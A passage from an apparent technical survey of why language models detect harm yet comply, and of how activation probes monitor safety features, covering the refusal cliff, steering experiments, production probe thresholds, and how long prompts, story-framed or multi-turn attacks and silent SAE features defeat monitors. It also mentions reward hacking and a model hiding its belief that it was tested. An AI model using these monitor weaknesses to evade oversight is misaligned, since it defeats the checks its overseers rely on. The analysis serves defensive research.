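| It is not connected to the output | Raise it over a wide range, at several layers and tokens | No dose produces a refusal, though the same method works with another feature |

One test is rarely enough, because strengthening a feature can also overcome an opponent. Suppose a model refuses when

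0.5a − q > 1

where a is the strength of the harm feature at the decision token and q is the push toward answering from the rest of the model.

| Cause of the failure | a | q | 0.5a − q | After adding 3 to a | After removing q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75, answers | 2.25, refuses | 0.75, answers |
| Opposed | 4 | 2 | 0, answers | 1.5, refuses | 2, refuses |

Steering produces a refusal whether the original feature was too weak or an opposing feature outweighed it, so successful steering doesn't prove that weakness caused the failure to refuse. Removing the opposing feature does distinguish the two cases.

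An opponent can cancel the harm feature by writing a vector that points against its direction, d, which lowers the feature's strength. It can also compete with the harm feature by strengthening a different feature that makes answering more likely, which leaves the harm feature unchanged. Someone who tracks only the harm feature would notice cancellation but not competition. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) documents what looks like competition, in a task where models sometimes output the wrong one of several candidate values. On the trials the model got wrong, a probe on the final layer recovered the correct value 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate. No attention or MLP blocks follow the final layer, so the wrong value must have received a higher score than the correct one.

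It is hard to test whether a feature is absent at the decision token, the one just before the answer. In the four models Reblitz-Richardson studied, the hidden states at this token vary along only 8 to 15 effective dimensions, out of thousands, so two unrelated directions overlap a good deal. In OLMo-3, even known moral directions overlapped with each other less at this token than the random baseline, so a low reading there couldn't show that moral content was missing. Copying the feature in and watching the output avoids this problem.

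Researchers also need to know which token determines the model's behavior, and it may not be the one where a probe works best. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found that half of the best probes for the difficulty of programming problems read the last token of the prompt, and the rest read one of the few tokens before it.

The explanation that a feature is not connected to the output needs the most care because it rests on a null result. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reports such a case in AI agents, where intervening on the model's correct belief changed nothing in either direction. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) found that even very large increases in harm recognition produced no refusals when the attention heads responsible for refusal were disabled.

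Steering can also fail because the probe's direction is not the one the model uses. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) counts this as one way the link between belief and action can break, because the model still isn't acting on information that is easy to read. That seems a fair description of the behavior, but a poorly chosen direction and a missing connection need different fixes.

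### Too weak, or sent to the wrong place?

*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) studied questions that have no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540 degrees. Models often answer them anyway. Across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction separated impossible math and coding questions from answerable ones with an average AUC of 0.939.

This direction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.087 with the safety refusal direction. Du and Hu conclude that models encode that these questions are impossible, but that this information does not reach the mechanism for refusing.

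A low cosine between two feature directions is weak evidence that the features are unconnected, because later layers can compute one from the other even when the directions are at right angles. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions, even though harmful requests are the ones the model refuses.

Du and Hu's steering results suggest that the impossibility feature does influence behavior. They subtracted it in Mistral-7B on impossible questions that the model had correctly flagged. The model stopped flagging them more often than it did after a random change of equal size, by 38 percentage points in math and 44 in coding. When they added the feature on answerable coding questions, the model treated 2.1% of them as invalid at doses of 5 and 10 standard deviations, 12.5% at 20, and 35.4% at 40.

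In Mistral-7B the feature is connected to the output, and a weak feature explains the failures at least as well as a signal that doesn't reach the output properly. Other models gave less consistent results, and steering Qwen3-14B on math failed in both directions. A more direct test would add the feature to the model's activations on impossible questions that it wrongly answered. The amount added would also matter, since 20 or 40 standard deviations is probably far outside the natural range.

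### Failed corrections in medical models

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. A probe on the model's hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2%, but its answers flagged only 45% of the hazards.

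The reported gap of 53 percentage points is the difference between two different measures. A fairer comparison uses the same false-alarm rate for the probe and the model. The model wrongly flagged about 16% of harmless cases. If the probe's readings follow bell curves, it would catch about 97% of hazards at that rate, so a gap would remain.

Part of the probe's success may come from writing style. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that recognized only the source of the text would reach an AUC of 83%.

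The team then tried several ways to correct the model. In the table, SAE steering raises 20 hazard-related features to their average values on hazards the model caught. Patching and vector steering both take the average difference in last-token activations between caught and missed hazards, scale it to length 1, and add it at layers 22 and 23.

| Intervention in Qwen 2.5 7B | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
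|---|---|---|
| SAE steering | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Vector steering, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Vector steering, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Basu and colleagues see fundamental limits to this kind of correction, but their results don't separate the four explanations. The best result came from the strongest intervention, so the signal could have been too weak. The probe averaged hidden states over all input tokens, while vector steering changed only the last token. The hazard feature could therefore have been strong earlier in the text and absent where the model decided. The steering vector had a cosine of only 0.50 with the direction that separates hazardous from harmless cases, so the team never directly strengthened the feature that made hazards detectable.

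In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B answered some medical exam questions correctly in most attempts but got them wrong in others after long reasoning. A probe could partly distinguish these errors from other errors, yet none of 29 steering setups improved the model's accuracy. The same steering code did increase refusals, so a programming mistake is unlikely. The probe's confidence on an example did not correlate with the effect of steering on it (r = −0.002).

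The signal was weak to begin with. The probe was right 71.6% of the time, while always guessing the more common kind of error would have been right 66.7% of the time. (The abstract calls 71.6% the balanced accuracy, which gives both kinds of error equal weight, but the paper's results put that at 62.3%.)

Liu argues that the error signal overlaps with the computation that produces correct answers. About 88% of the signal's direction coincided with a general difference between right and wrong answers. Erasing the signal lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions did no harm. If so, the model uses the direction for several things at once, and pushing along it helps with some and hurts others, which none of the four explanations covers.

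Timing may also matter, because Liu's main probe read the last token of the finished response, after the model had already made its mistake. At the end of the prompt, the probe's accuracy was only 54.4%, compared with 50% for chance. Much of the signal could therefore be a result of the error, rather than information that was present beforehand and that the model failed to use.

### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

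Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction at different tokens, which helps to explain how a model can detect harm and still comply. They started from the observation that removing the formatting tokens after the user's instruction made models refuse far fewer harmful requests, which suggests that refusal often forms at those tokens.

Models sometimes accepted harmful requests and refused harmless ones. At the last token of the instruction, the hidden states of accepted harmful requests were closer to those of refused harmful requests, and the hidden states of refused harmless requests were closer to those of accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, the states instead grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse. Information about harm was therefore available at the end of the instruction even when the model went on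 to comply.

An accepted request can be closer to the harmful group than to the harmless one and still have a weaker harm signal than refused requests do. If harmless requests average 0 along the harmfulness direction and refused harmful ones average 10, an accepted request at 6 counts as harmful, although its signal is 40% weaker than the refused average. Karne's readings in Gemma showed a weaker signal in harmful requests that the model answered. So the model may have recognized the harm but failed to turn that into refusal, or the signal may have been too weak to trigger refusal.

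The test that separated the two directions asked whether a request could cause harm and counted "No" as a refusal. A discussion of the work by Zhao and colleagues included the objection that answering "No" to a question isn't declining to answer it. The team replied that the refusal direction may mainly produce words of refusal, and that it's unclear whether models have a deeper concept of declining.

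Reblitz-Richardson found a similar separation in GPT-OSS-20B, but the causal evidence is less consistent. Steering along the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the judgments in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it first seemed to reverse 23%, but it reversed none when the experiment was repeated with a random direction of equal length as a control.

Post-training seems to build much of the connection from harmfulness to refusal. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory post, reports that harmfulness directions from late in pretraining steer the finished assistant only modestly, while directions from any stage of post-training work much better. Weng and colleagues similarly found that raw models mainly lack the push toward refusal. If a weak connection is the problem, training could target it directly, as Chua and colleagues do with HARC, which couples the harmfulness and refusal directions.

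### The refusal cliff

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before answering. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong et al., 2025) investigates why some of these models seem to recognize a harmful request while reasoning and then comply anyway.

Yin and colleagues trained a probe on the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each text. The 256 training examples were refusals of harmful prompts from AdvBench and normal replies from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations. The probe's output, σ(⟨w, h⟩ + b), serves as a refusal score between 0 and 1. It classified more than 95% of held-out examples correctly. They then computed the score at every token, from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the score gradually rose and leveled off at a level comparable to that in well-aligned models. It then dropped sharply over the last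 few tokens, which are a fixed marker that closes the reasoning in every response. They call this drop a refusal cliff. It was larger in deeper layers, and well-aligned models had little or no cliff.

The researchers suspected that some attention heads suppress refusal at the closing marker. The marker's wording never changes, so any information about the request in its hidden state must come through attention. To find these heads, they projected each head's output at the cliff into the residual stream separately and applied the probe's weights without the final sigmoid. Most heads contributed little, but a few contributed strongly against refusal.

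Removing the 3% of heads with the most negative contributions brought the attack success rate below 10%. In a model with Llama-3.1-8B's design, which has 1,024 heads, 3% is about 31 heads. The refusal score more than doubled when the team removed 10% of the heads, but they didn't measure attack success at that setting because removing so many heads can make the output collapse.

This result favors opposition over the other three explanations. Removing heads can't add information that never reached the decision token, and it wouldn't help if the refusal feature had no influence on the output. A weak feature could still be part of the problem, because even a weak feature might affect the output once the opposition is removed.

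Attack success here is the share of responses that a safety classifier marks as harmful, so a garbled reply counts as a failed attack. The team rescaled the heads' output to prevent collapse, which makes garbled replies less likely. Removing an equal number of random heads would show whether the effect is specific to the chosen heads, and testing harmless requests would show whether the model had started refusing everything.

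When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the cliff also shrank and refusals increased, so longer reasoning can lower refusal strength. Other tokens may dilute the refusal signal, as happens in the bracket-counting circuit that Gao and colleagues found.

### What the refusal score measures

The probe may have learned to detect harm as much as refusal. Its refusal examples all came from harmful prompts, and its normal replies came from everyday conversations. The test on JailbreakBench doesn't resolve this, because those prompts are also harmful. A chain of thought about committing a crime might therefore get a high score because of its topic, even if the model was never about to refuse. Training the probe on harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses would separate harm from refusal.

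The score may also be miscalibrated in the middle of the reasoning. The constant b comes from final tokens, and hidden states at other tokens can differ along w for reasons unrelated to refusal. Suppose a harmless request gives ⟨w, h⟩ + b = −3 at the final token, for a score of 0.05. If mid-reasoning states all shift by 5 along w, the same request would get +2 there, for a score of 0.88. Yin and colleagues plot the average score on normal prompts, which would reveal a large shift. Comparing harmful and harmless prompts separately at each position would be a better check. Well-aligned models show no cliff, which is also evidence that closing markers don't automatically produce low scores.

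Another solution is to train a separate probe for each position and look at which errors increase. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) did this for models that reason in a series of six internal vectors instead of words. The probes detected 887 of 1,000 examples primed for misaligned reasoning at the first vector, but only 563 at the sixth. The number of ordinary examples they classified correctly barely changed, from 906 to 917. If the probes had just become less reliable, we'd expect more mistakes on both groups, so the pattern suggests that the signal itself faded.

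The function σ also hides differences in strength, because it compresses large values. In the table, the reading falls by the same amount at each step.

| ⟨w, h⟩ + b | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal score | 0.9997 | 0.998 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

The first two steps barely change the score, while the last three lower it from 0.98 to 0.12, so a steady decline can look like a plateau followed by a sharp drop. Two models with scores of 0.98 and 0.9997 also seem equally inclined to refuse, although the reading in one is twice as high as in the other. Whether this affects the published curves depends on how close their plateaus are to 1. Plotting ⟨w, h⟩ + b itself, as the team did for individual heads, would show whether it does. Dividing ⟨w, h⟩ by the norm would also show whether refusal had lost relative strength.

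### When a reasoning model decides

If the model decides early in its reasoning, the cliff may only reflect that decision. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found early decisions in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model also used in the cliff study. They picked 32 prompts on which the model sometimes refused and sometimes complied, depending on its chain of thought. Then they kept the first part of a chain, had the model write the rest ten times, and measured how much the outcomes varied. In many cases, fixing the first sentence removed almost all the variation.

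Small differences in the wording of the reasoning could determine whether the model refused. On one prompt, it refused in all 15 attempts when the reasoning began by noting that someone was asking how to commit identity theft, but almost always complied when the reasoning began by trying to figure out how someone might do it. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became settled more gradually.

Yamaguchi and colleagues chose prompts on which the reasoning changed the outcome, so early decisions may be less common on other requests. Both studies could also be right if the opening sentence leads the suppressing heads to act at the end. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2026) places the failure between the opening and the end, in reasoning steps where models override their initial recognition of harm.

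One could test these accounts by applying the refusal probe to chains that begin with each of the two sentences about identity theft. If the score is equally high in the middle of both, the probe is probably detecting the topic, since only one of them leads to a refusal. If the score is low from the start in chains that end in compliance, the decision came long before the closing marker.

Editing an agent's written reasoning may influence its decisions more reliably than editing its hidden states. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that inserting a single suggestion into an agent's reasoning strongly changed which action it preferred. Editing a hidden representation had no reliable effect, even though the agent's decisiveness was easy to read from it.

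### Training on the largest drops

Yin and colleagues used the cliff to choose data for repairing two models. For each harmful prompt in WildJailbreak, a training set of about 40,000 examples, they computed

misalignment score = refusal score at the plateau − refusal score at the end

and trained the models on the 700 examples with the largest drops. The table compares this with other ways of choosing data. The attack success rates are for the models with 8 and 7 billion parameters, in that order, and MMLU-Pro is a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

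| Training data | Examples | Attack success, JailbreakBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak | MMLU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0%, 31.2% | 19.0%, 38.0% | 42.7%, 45.4% |
| Full set | about 40,000 | 2.5%, 1.0% | 2.0%, 1.0% | 40.7%, 42.9% |
| Keyword rules | 21,566 | 1.0%, 2.5% | 5.2%, 2.4% | 40.8%, 43.4% |
| Chosen by a safety classifier | 5,616 | 4.0%, 1.5% | 6.5%, 1.8% | 40.8%, 43.7% |
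| Largest drops | 700 | 5.0%, 3.0% | 6.0%, 6.0% | 41.7%, 44.7% |

The paper gives two figures for the share of data this takes. The abstract's 1.7% agrees with the table, since 700 out of 40,000 is 1.75%, but the introduction's 1.3% doesn't. The introduction also says that attack success fell below 5%, but the results in the table range from 3% to 6%.

Training on 700 examples removed most of the harmful responses and reduced MMLU-Pro accuracy less than training on the larger sets did. But the remaining attack success rate on WildJailbreak was three to six times as high as after full training, so Yin and colleagues are generous in calling the two comparable in safety.

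The paper also defines the plateau in two ways, as an average in the introduction and as the highest score during the reasoning in the method section. A maximum tends to be higher in longer texts by chance alone, so the second definition could favor prompts that lead to long reasoning.

A successful repair doesn't confirm that the heads that suppress the refusal feature caused the problem, because fine-tuning can change any part of the model. It might strengthen the feature, weaken those heads, or change how the model begins its reasoning. Measuring the same heads after training would help distinguish these possibilities. The comparison also lacks a group of 700 randomly chosen examples, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from selecting examples with large drops and how much from training on any 700 refusals.

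## Monitoring how strong a feature is

A monitor measures a feature's strength while people are using the model and raises an alarm when the reading leaves a set range. Probes suit this job because the model already computes the hidden states they use, so a probe adds only a small calculation on each one. Besides choosing a feature direction, the monitor's designers have to decide whether to measure raw or relative strength, at which layer and on which tokens to measure it, what readings count as normal, and how far from normal a reading must be to raise an alarm.

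### Raw or relative strength

A linear probe scores a hidden state h as ⟨w, h⟩ + b. Multiplying h by a positive factor s changes the score to s⟨w, h⟩ + b. Because b stays the same, scaling alone can move a state across the threshold. The table applies the earlier example probe, with w of length 2 along d and b = −6, to the example state with norm 20 and strength 4.

| Length multiplied by | 0.47 | 0.92 | 1 | 1.08 | 1.53 |
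|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 1.9 | 3.7 | 4 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Score | −2.2 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| Probability from the probe | 10% | 80% | 88% | 93% | 99.8% |
| Relative strength | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Typical changes are 8% in the Llama and Qwen models that Aparin and Gaintseva measured and 53% in Gemma-2-9B-it. In a model like Gemma, a raw score could therefore rise or fall a lot without any change in what the next block reads.

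Relative strength avoids this, but normalizing can discard useful information. While a token carries a massive activation, a monitor of relative strength would show the feature as almost gone, even though its raw strength is unchanged if its direction doesn't overlap with that of the massive activation. The feature becomes readable again once a late block subtracts the massive value. The norm also helps predict how well a feature will persist through the remaining layers, which relative strength alone can't do.

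Recording both a feature's strength and the norm adds almost no overhead and lets a developer compute either raw or normalized strength. The choice may hardly matter for texts like those in the training data, since normalizing barely changed probe accuracy in Aparin and Gaintseva's tests. It matters more when new traffic has different norms from the traffic used to set the threshold. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) use hidden states from before normalization, so their scores can shift when the norms change.

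### Layer, normal range and alarm level

McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B because an early version of their probe worked best there in cross-validation. That is a sensible way to find where a feature is easiest to read, but to find where its strength decides behavior, one would compare layers by how well the reading separates harmful requests the model refuses from those it answers. A threshold set at one layer won't work at another layer, because activation norms grow with depth.

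Interpreting a reading also requires a comparison group. Suppose a harm reading is three standard deviations above the average for everyday chat, a level that about one everyday chat in 740 would reach. If questions from security professionals average two standard deviations above everyday chat, with the same spread, about one in six of them would reach that level. The comparison group should resemble the monitored traffic in topic and length, and the readings should come from the same position in the text, because a probe calibrated on final tokens can be wrong on tokens in the middle.

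The right alarm threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each threshold to minimize a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for flagging ordinary traffic, 5 for missing an attack, and 2 for flagging harmless security questions.

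Weights like these move the threshold a long way. Suppose harmless readings average 0 and harmful readings average D, both following bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. If false alarms have k times the weight of misses, the best threshold is

θ = D/2 + ln(k)/D

With D = 3 and equal weights, the threshold θ is 1.5 and both error rates are 6.7%. With weights of 50 and 5, k is 10 and θ rises to 2.27, which lowers the false alarm rate to 1.2% but raises the miss rate to 23%.

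### How a long text hides a short signal

A text has one hidden state per token, and the monitor has to turn all their readings into one decision. Suppose a text has 2,000 tokens, and each reading includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A harmful passage adds 3 to the readings of 20 adjacent tokens. There are at least three ways to combine the readings:

- **Average all tokens.** The passage raises the average by 20 × 3 / 2,000 = 0.03. The standard error of the average is 1/√2,000, or 0.022, so the signal is only about 1.3 standard errors above zero.
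- **Take the highest token.** The highest of the 20 harmful readings is typically about 4.9, while the highest of 2,000 readings of pure noise is about 3.4.
- **Take the highest 20-token average.** A window that covers the passage averages 3, with a standard error of 1/√20, or 0.22. The signal is about 13 standard errors above zero.

The next table shows how often each method catches the passage. The alarm level is set separately for each length so that at most 1% of harmless texts raise an alarm.

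| Length of text | Average of all tokens | Highest token | Highest 20-token average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 16% | 81% | nearly 100% |
| 20,000 tokens | 3% | 45% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 1% | 10% | nearly 100% |

A developer may set the alarm level on short texts and then apply it to long ones. If the alarm uses the highest token reading, a level of about 4.4 gives 1% false alarms at 2,000 tokens. In a million tokens of pure noise, about five readings would exceed that level, so 99% of harmless texts that long would raise an alarm. If the alarm instead uses the moving average with a level of 2, noise would almost never trigger it even in a million tokens, and it would still catch nearly every harmful passage.

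These figures assume that noise is independent across tokens. Neighboring tokens share a topic and exchange information through attention, so their errors are probably correlated. If 20 neighboring tokens carry only as much information as five independent ones, the signal is 6.7 standard errors above zero instead of 13, and an alarm level of 2 would no longer be safe for a million tokens. The window also has to be close to the passage's length. A 200-token window dilutes the same 20 tokens to an average of 0.3, which is 4.2 standard errors above zero even if the noise is independent.

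### Long prompts in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues had this problem with inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training on very long prompts takes a lot of computing resources, so they trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on both short and long ones. They built the long prompts from code repositories and, for the attacks, inserted a harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

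Several of the probes use attention, which here means a weighted average in which the probe learns how much each token should count:

score = Σ exp(⟨q, yⱼ⟩) · ⟨v, yⱼ⟩ / Σ exp(⟨q, yⱼ⟩)

Here yⱼ is the hidden state of token j after a small network transforms it, q determines the token's weight, and v determines its reading. The full probe sums one such score per "head". Because of the small network, these scores are not strengths along a single feature direction, but the probe combines tokens with the same arithmetic.

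Learned weights don't prevent dilution. Suppose each harmful token gets 100 times the weight of an ordinary one. The 20 harmful tokens then have half the total weight in the 2,000-token text, but 0.2% in a million-token text.

| Method | How it combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Average of all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | Weighted average of all tokens | 87.88% | 0.0% |
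| Linear probe | Highest value of a running average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention probe | Highest token for each head | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Attention probe | Highest weighted average over 10 tokens | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | Reads the text | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The pattern is much like the worked example. The averaging linear probe flagged 0.87% of long attacks and 0.5% of long harmless prompts, so an alarm from it meant very little. Taking the highest token caught every attack but flagged 44% of harmless prompts, as one would expect from an alarm level set on short texts. The running average gives half its weight to the current token and half to everything before it, which smooths noise only about as well as averaging three tokens, and it still raised many false alarms. (Kramár and colleagues write at one point that attention probes trigger too often on long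 prompts, but in their results the plain version flagged no long harmless prompts and missed most of the attacks.)

They chose the probe with the 10-token window for further experiments. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts worked about as well, missing 1.34% of long attacks and flagging 1.17% of long harmless prompts, but training it took 22 times the resources of training on short prompts.

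A better way of combining tokens solves only the length problem. The selected probe still missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as part of a story. Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. One variant of the probe had an overall weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Kramár and colleagues write that this variant outperforms all the language models they tested. The probes' advantage is their cost, which was more than 10,000 times lower.

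Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a language model by setting two thresholds on the probe's score. A low score clears the request, a high score flags it, and a score in between sends it to the language model. With about 8% of requests going to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either method alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. A middle range also seems to represent a feature that comes in degrees better than a single cutoff between present and absent. Google has since deployed probes based on this work in Gemini products.

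### When averaging works better

McKenzie and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about how to combine tokens. They trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical or investment advice, in which the model's output could lead to significant harm. Of the six methods they compared, the best three were an attention-weighted average, an average weighted by the probe's own scores, and a plain average. Taking the highest-scoring token or the highest average over a window of tokens was generally worse, and using only the last token was consistently poor.

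Their explanation is that the stakes of a conversation often depend on the whole conversation rather than one passage. The worked example gives the same result if the signal is spread out, so that each of the 2,000 tokens gains 0.2 instead of 20 tokens gaining 3. The overall average is then 8.9 standard errors above zero, but the highest token rises only from about 3.4 to 3.6, and any given 20-token average gains less than one standard error. The two studies therefore don't conflict. A monitor for a harmful request hidden in a code repository should detect a short peak, while a monitor for the general seriousness of a conversation should average over all its tokens.

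The high-stakes probe could fail when a prompt mixed high-stakes and low-stakes requests. A request for instructions on harassing people in the street got a lower score when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona. Single words could also cause errors. The probe classified a question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

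Across six outside datasets, the probes had an average AUC above 0.91, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, and the team had removed ambiguous cases. If only 100 conversations in 100,000 were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 of them at the same rates and raise 999 false alarms, so about 4% of its alarms would be correct. McKenzie and colleagues recommend using probes as a first filter before a check that takes more compute, not as monitors that act on users directly.

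Adding as few as 32 labeled examples from the setting where the probes would run improved their performance. With more examples, they outperformed the best prompted language model. Some of the original errors may therefore have come from an unsuitable comparison group, though retraining changes a probe's direction as well as its cutoff.

### SAE features that fail to fire

SAE features are convenient as monitors because they come with labels and need no training examples. But people usually label a feature by looking at texts that activate it, so they don't see the texts it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured these misses in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They gave a language model 15 short texts that activate a feature and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They didn't give the language model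 a description of the feature, so a bad label couldn't cause a miss.

In an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features scored at least 0.9 for interpretability. When each of these was tested on ten new texts, 82 activated on at most half of the texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Ten texts is a small sample. A feature that activates on 80% of such texts overall would activate on five or fewer of ten about 3% of the time, so chance could explain some of the 82 but almost none of the 23.

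The new texts could have been poor imitations, so people compared them with the originals without knowing which was which. They rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

Larger SAEs were less sensitive in all seven designs tested. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. One known cause of misses is feature absorption, in which a general feature doesn't activate because a more specific one has. For example, a mathematics feature may not activate on algebra if the SAE also has an algebra feature. Similarly, a general feature for harmful requests might not activate on a phishing email if the SAE also has a phishing feature. Monitoring a group of related features would reduce this risk.

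The averages are probably too favorable for the features a safety monitor would need. Tian and colleagues left out features that activated too rarely to provide 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and features that often stopped activating when the text was shortened. At the largest size, these filters removed 79% of features. The removed features are likely to include those for rare dangers and for harm that becomes clear only over a long passage.

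A miss in this study means that the activation was zero, which could reflect a value just below the SAE's cutoff or no signal at all. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they don't meaningfully include activation strength. How to fix a monitor's misses depends on which it was, so one could check the encoder's values before the cutoff on the missed texts. If most are just below the cutoff, lowering it would recover those texts but cause more false alarms. If they are no higher than on unrelated texts, the feature doesn't cover those cases, and changing the cutoff won't help.

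### Alarms for a feature that is too weak

All the monitors described so far raise an alarm when a reading is too high, and newer ones do the same for the behavior of AI agents. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, describes probes for an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, where a model gets a good score by cheating on a task.

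For a protective feature such as refusal, the danger is instead that it is too weak. An alarm that goes off whenever the feature is weak doesn't work, because a refusal feature should be weak on nearly every request. Suppose 100 requests in 100,000 are harmful, and the model refuses 90 of them and answers 10. If the refusal feature is strong only when the model refuses, the alarm would go off 99,910 times to catch 10 failures.

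The monitor therefore needs to know when the feature ought to be active:

alarm if harm reading > θ₁ and refusal strength < θ₂

If the harm probe detects 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the number of alarms falls to about 1,008, of which 9 are real failures. Most of the remaining false alarms come from the harm probe, so improving the refusal reading would hardly reduce them.

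The assumption of 90% may be too generous for harmful requests that a model answers. In Karne's readings, a harm threshold of two standard deviations would miss the average harmful request that Gemma answered, so the condition would fail in the cases where the protective feature is too weak.

A condition that doesn't depend on the model's own harm feature would avoid this. A separate classifier could read the request, or a developer could set rules based on actions, such as requiring a feature for caution to be active before an agent deletes files or transfers money. The developer would first have to show that the feature is normally active before those actions, and how strongly.

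The choice of tokens also depends on whether the feature is harmful or protective. Taking the highest reading makes sense for a harmful feature, but for a protective one it would hide a late drop such as the refusal cliff. The lowest reading isn't reliable either, because the lowest of 2,000 readings of pure noise is about 3.4 standard deviations below average. It makes more sense to read a protective feature just before the model answers or acts, and to compare that reading with ones from the same position in cases where the model behaved well.

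### Persona vectors and gradual change

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are feature directions for character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an automated procedure that starts from a plain-language description of a trait and computes the vector as the difference between mean activations with and without the trait. Developers can then subtract the vector to suppress the trait, or project hidden states onto it to monitor how strong the trait is.

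Monitoring traits is useful partly because fine-tuning can shift a model's character unintentionally. Suppose fine-tuning raises the average reading for an unwanted trait by 0.3 standard deviations. This is too small to notice in a single conversation, because it moves a typical reading only from the 50th percentile of the old distribution to the 62nd. But if a developer compares 400 conversations from before fine-tuning with 400 from after, the difference is about 4.2 standard errors. A developer who wants to catch both sudden and gradual changes therefore needs one alarm on individual conversations and another on the average over many.

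Fine-tuning may also change a trait's direction. If the old and new directions had a cosine similarity of 0.5, a monitor using the old one would show only about half the trait's real strength. The developer might conclude that the trait had weakened when it hadn't. Developers could detect the shift by recomputing the direction after each round of training and comparing it with the old one.

The textbook also describes later work that extracts two vectors for each Big Five personality trait, one for each end of the scale. Unlike a single axis, separate vectors can distinguish a model that expresses the opposite of a trait from one that expresses neither the trait nor its opposite.

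### How far developers rely on internal monitors

Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that tools for translating activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but that these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

The reason to develop monitors of feature strength is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that researchers still understand little about how well many monitoring techniques work and where they fail.

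A monitor that produces text still leaves open how strong a feature is. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One describes a hidden state in words, and the other tries to rebuild it from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it.

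Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate, so the descriptions may omit weak features. If the error is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, omitting a feature with strength 4 from the description of a state with norm 20 adds at most 16/400, or 4%, of the state's squared length to the error. Omitting one with strength 1 adds at most 0.25%. A safety-relevant feature could be strong enough to affect behavior but contribute too little to the hidden state for the description to include it. Researchers could test this by adding known amounts of a feature to hidden states and finding the strength at which the descriptions begin to mention it.

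## Strengthening a safety-relevant feature that is too weak

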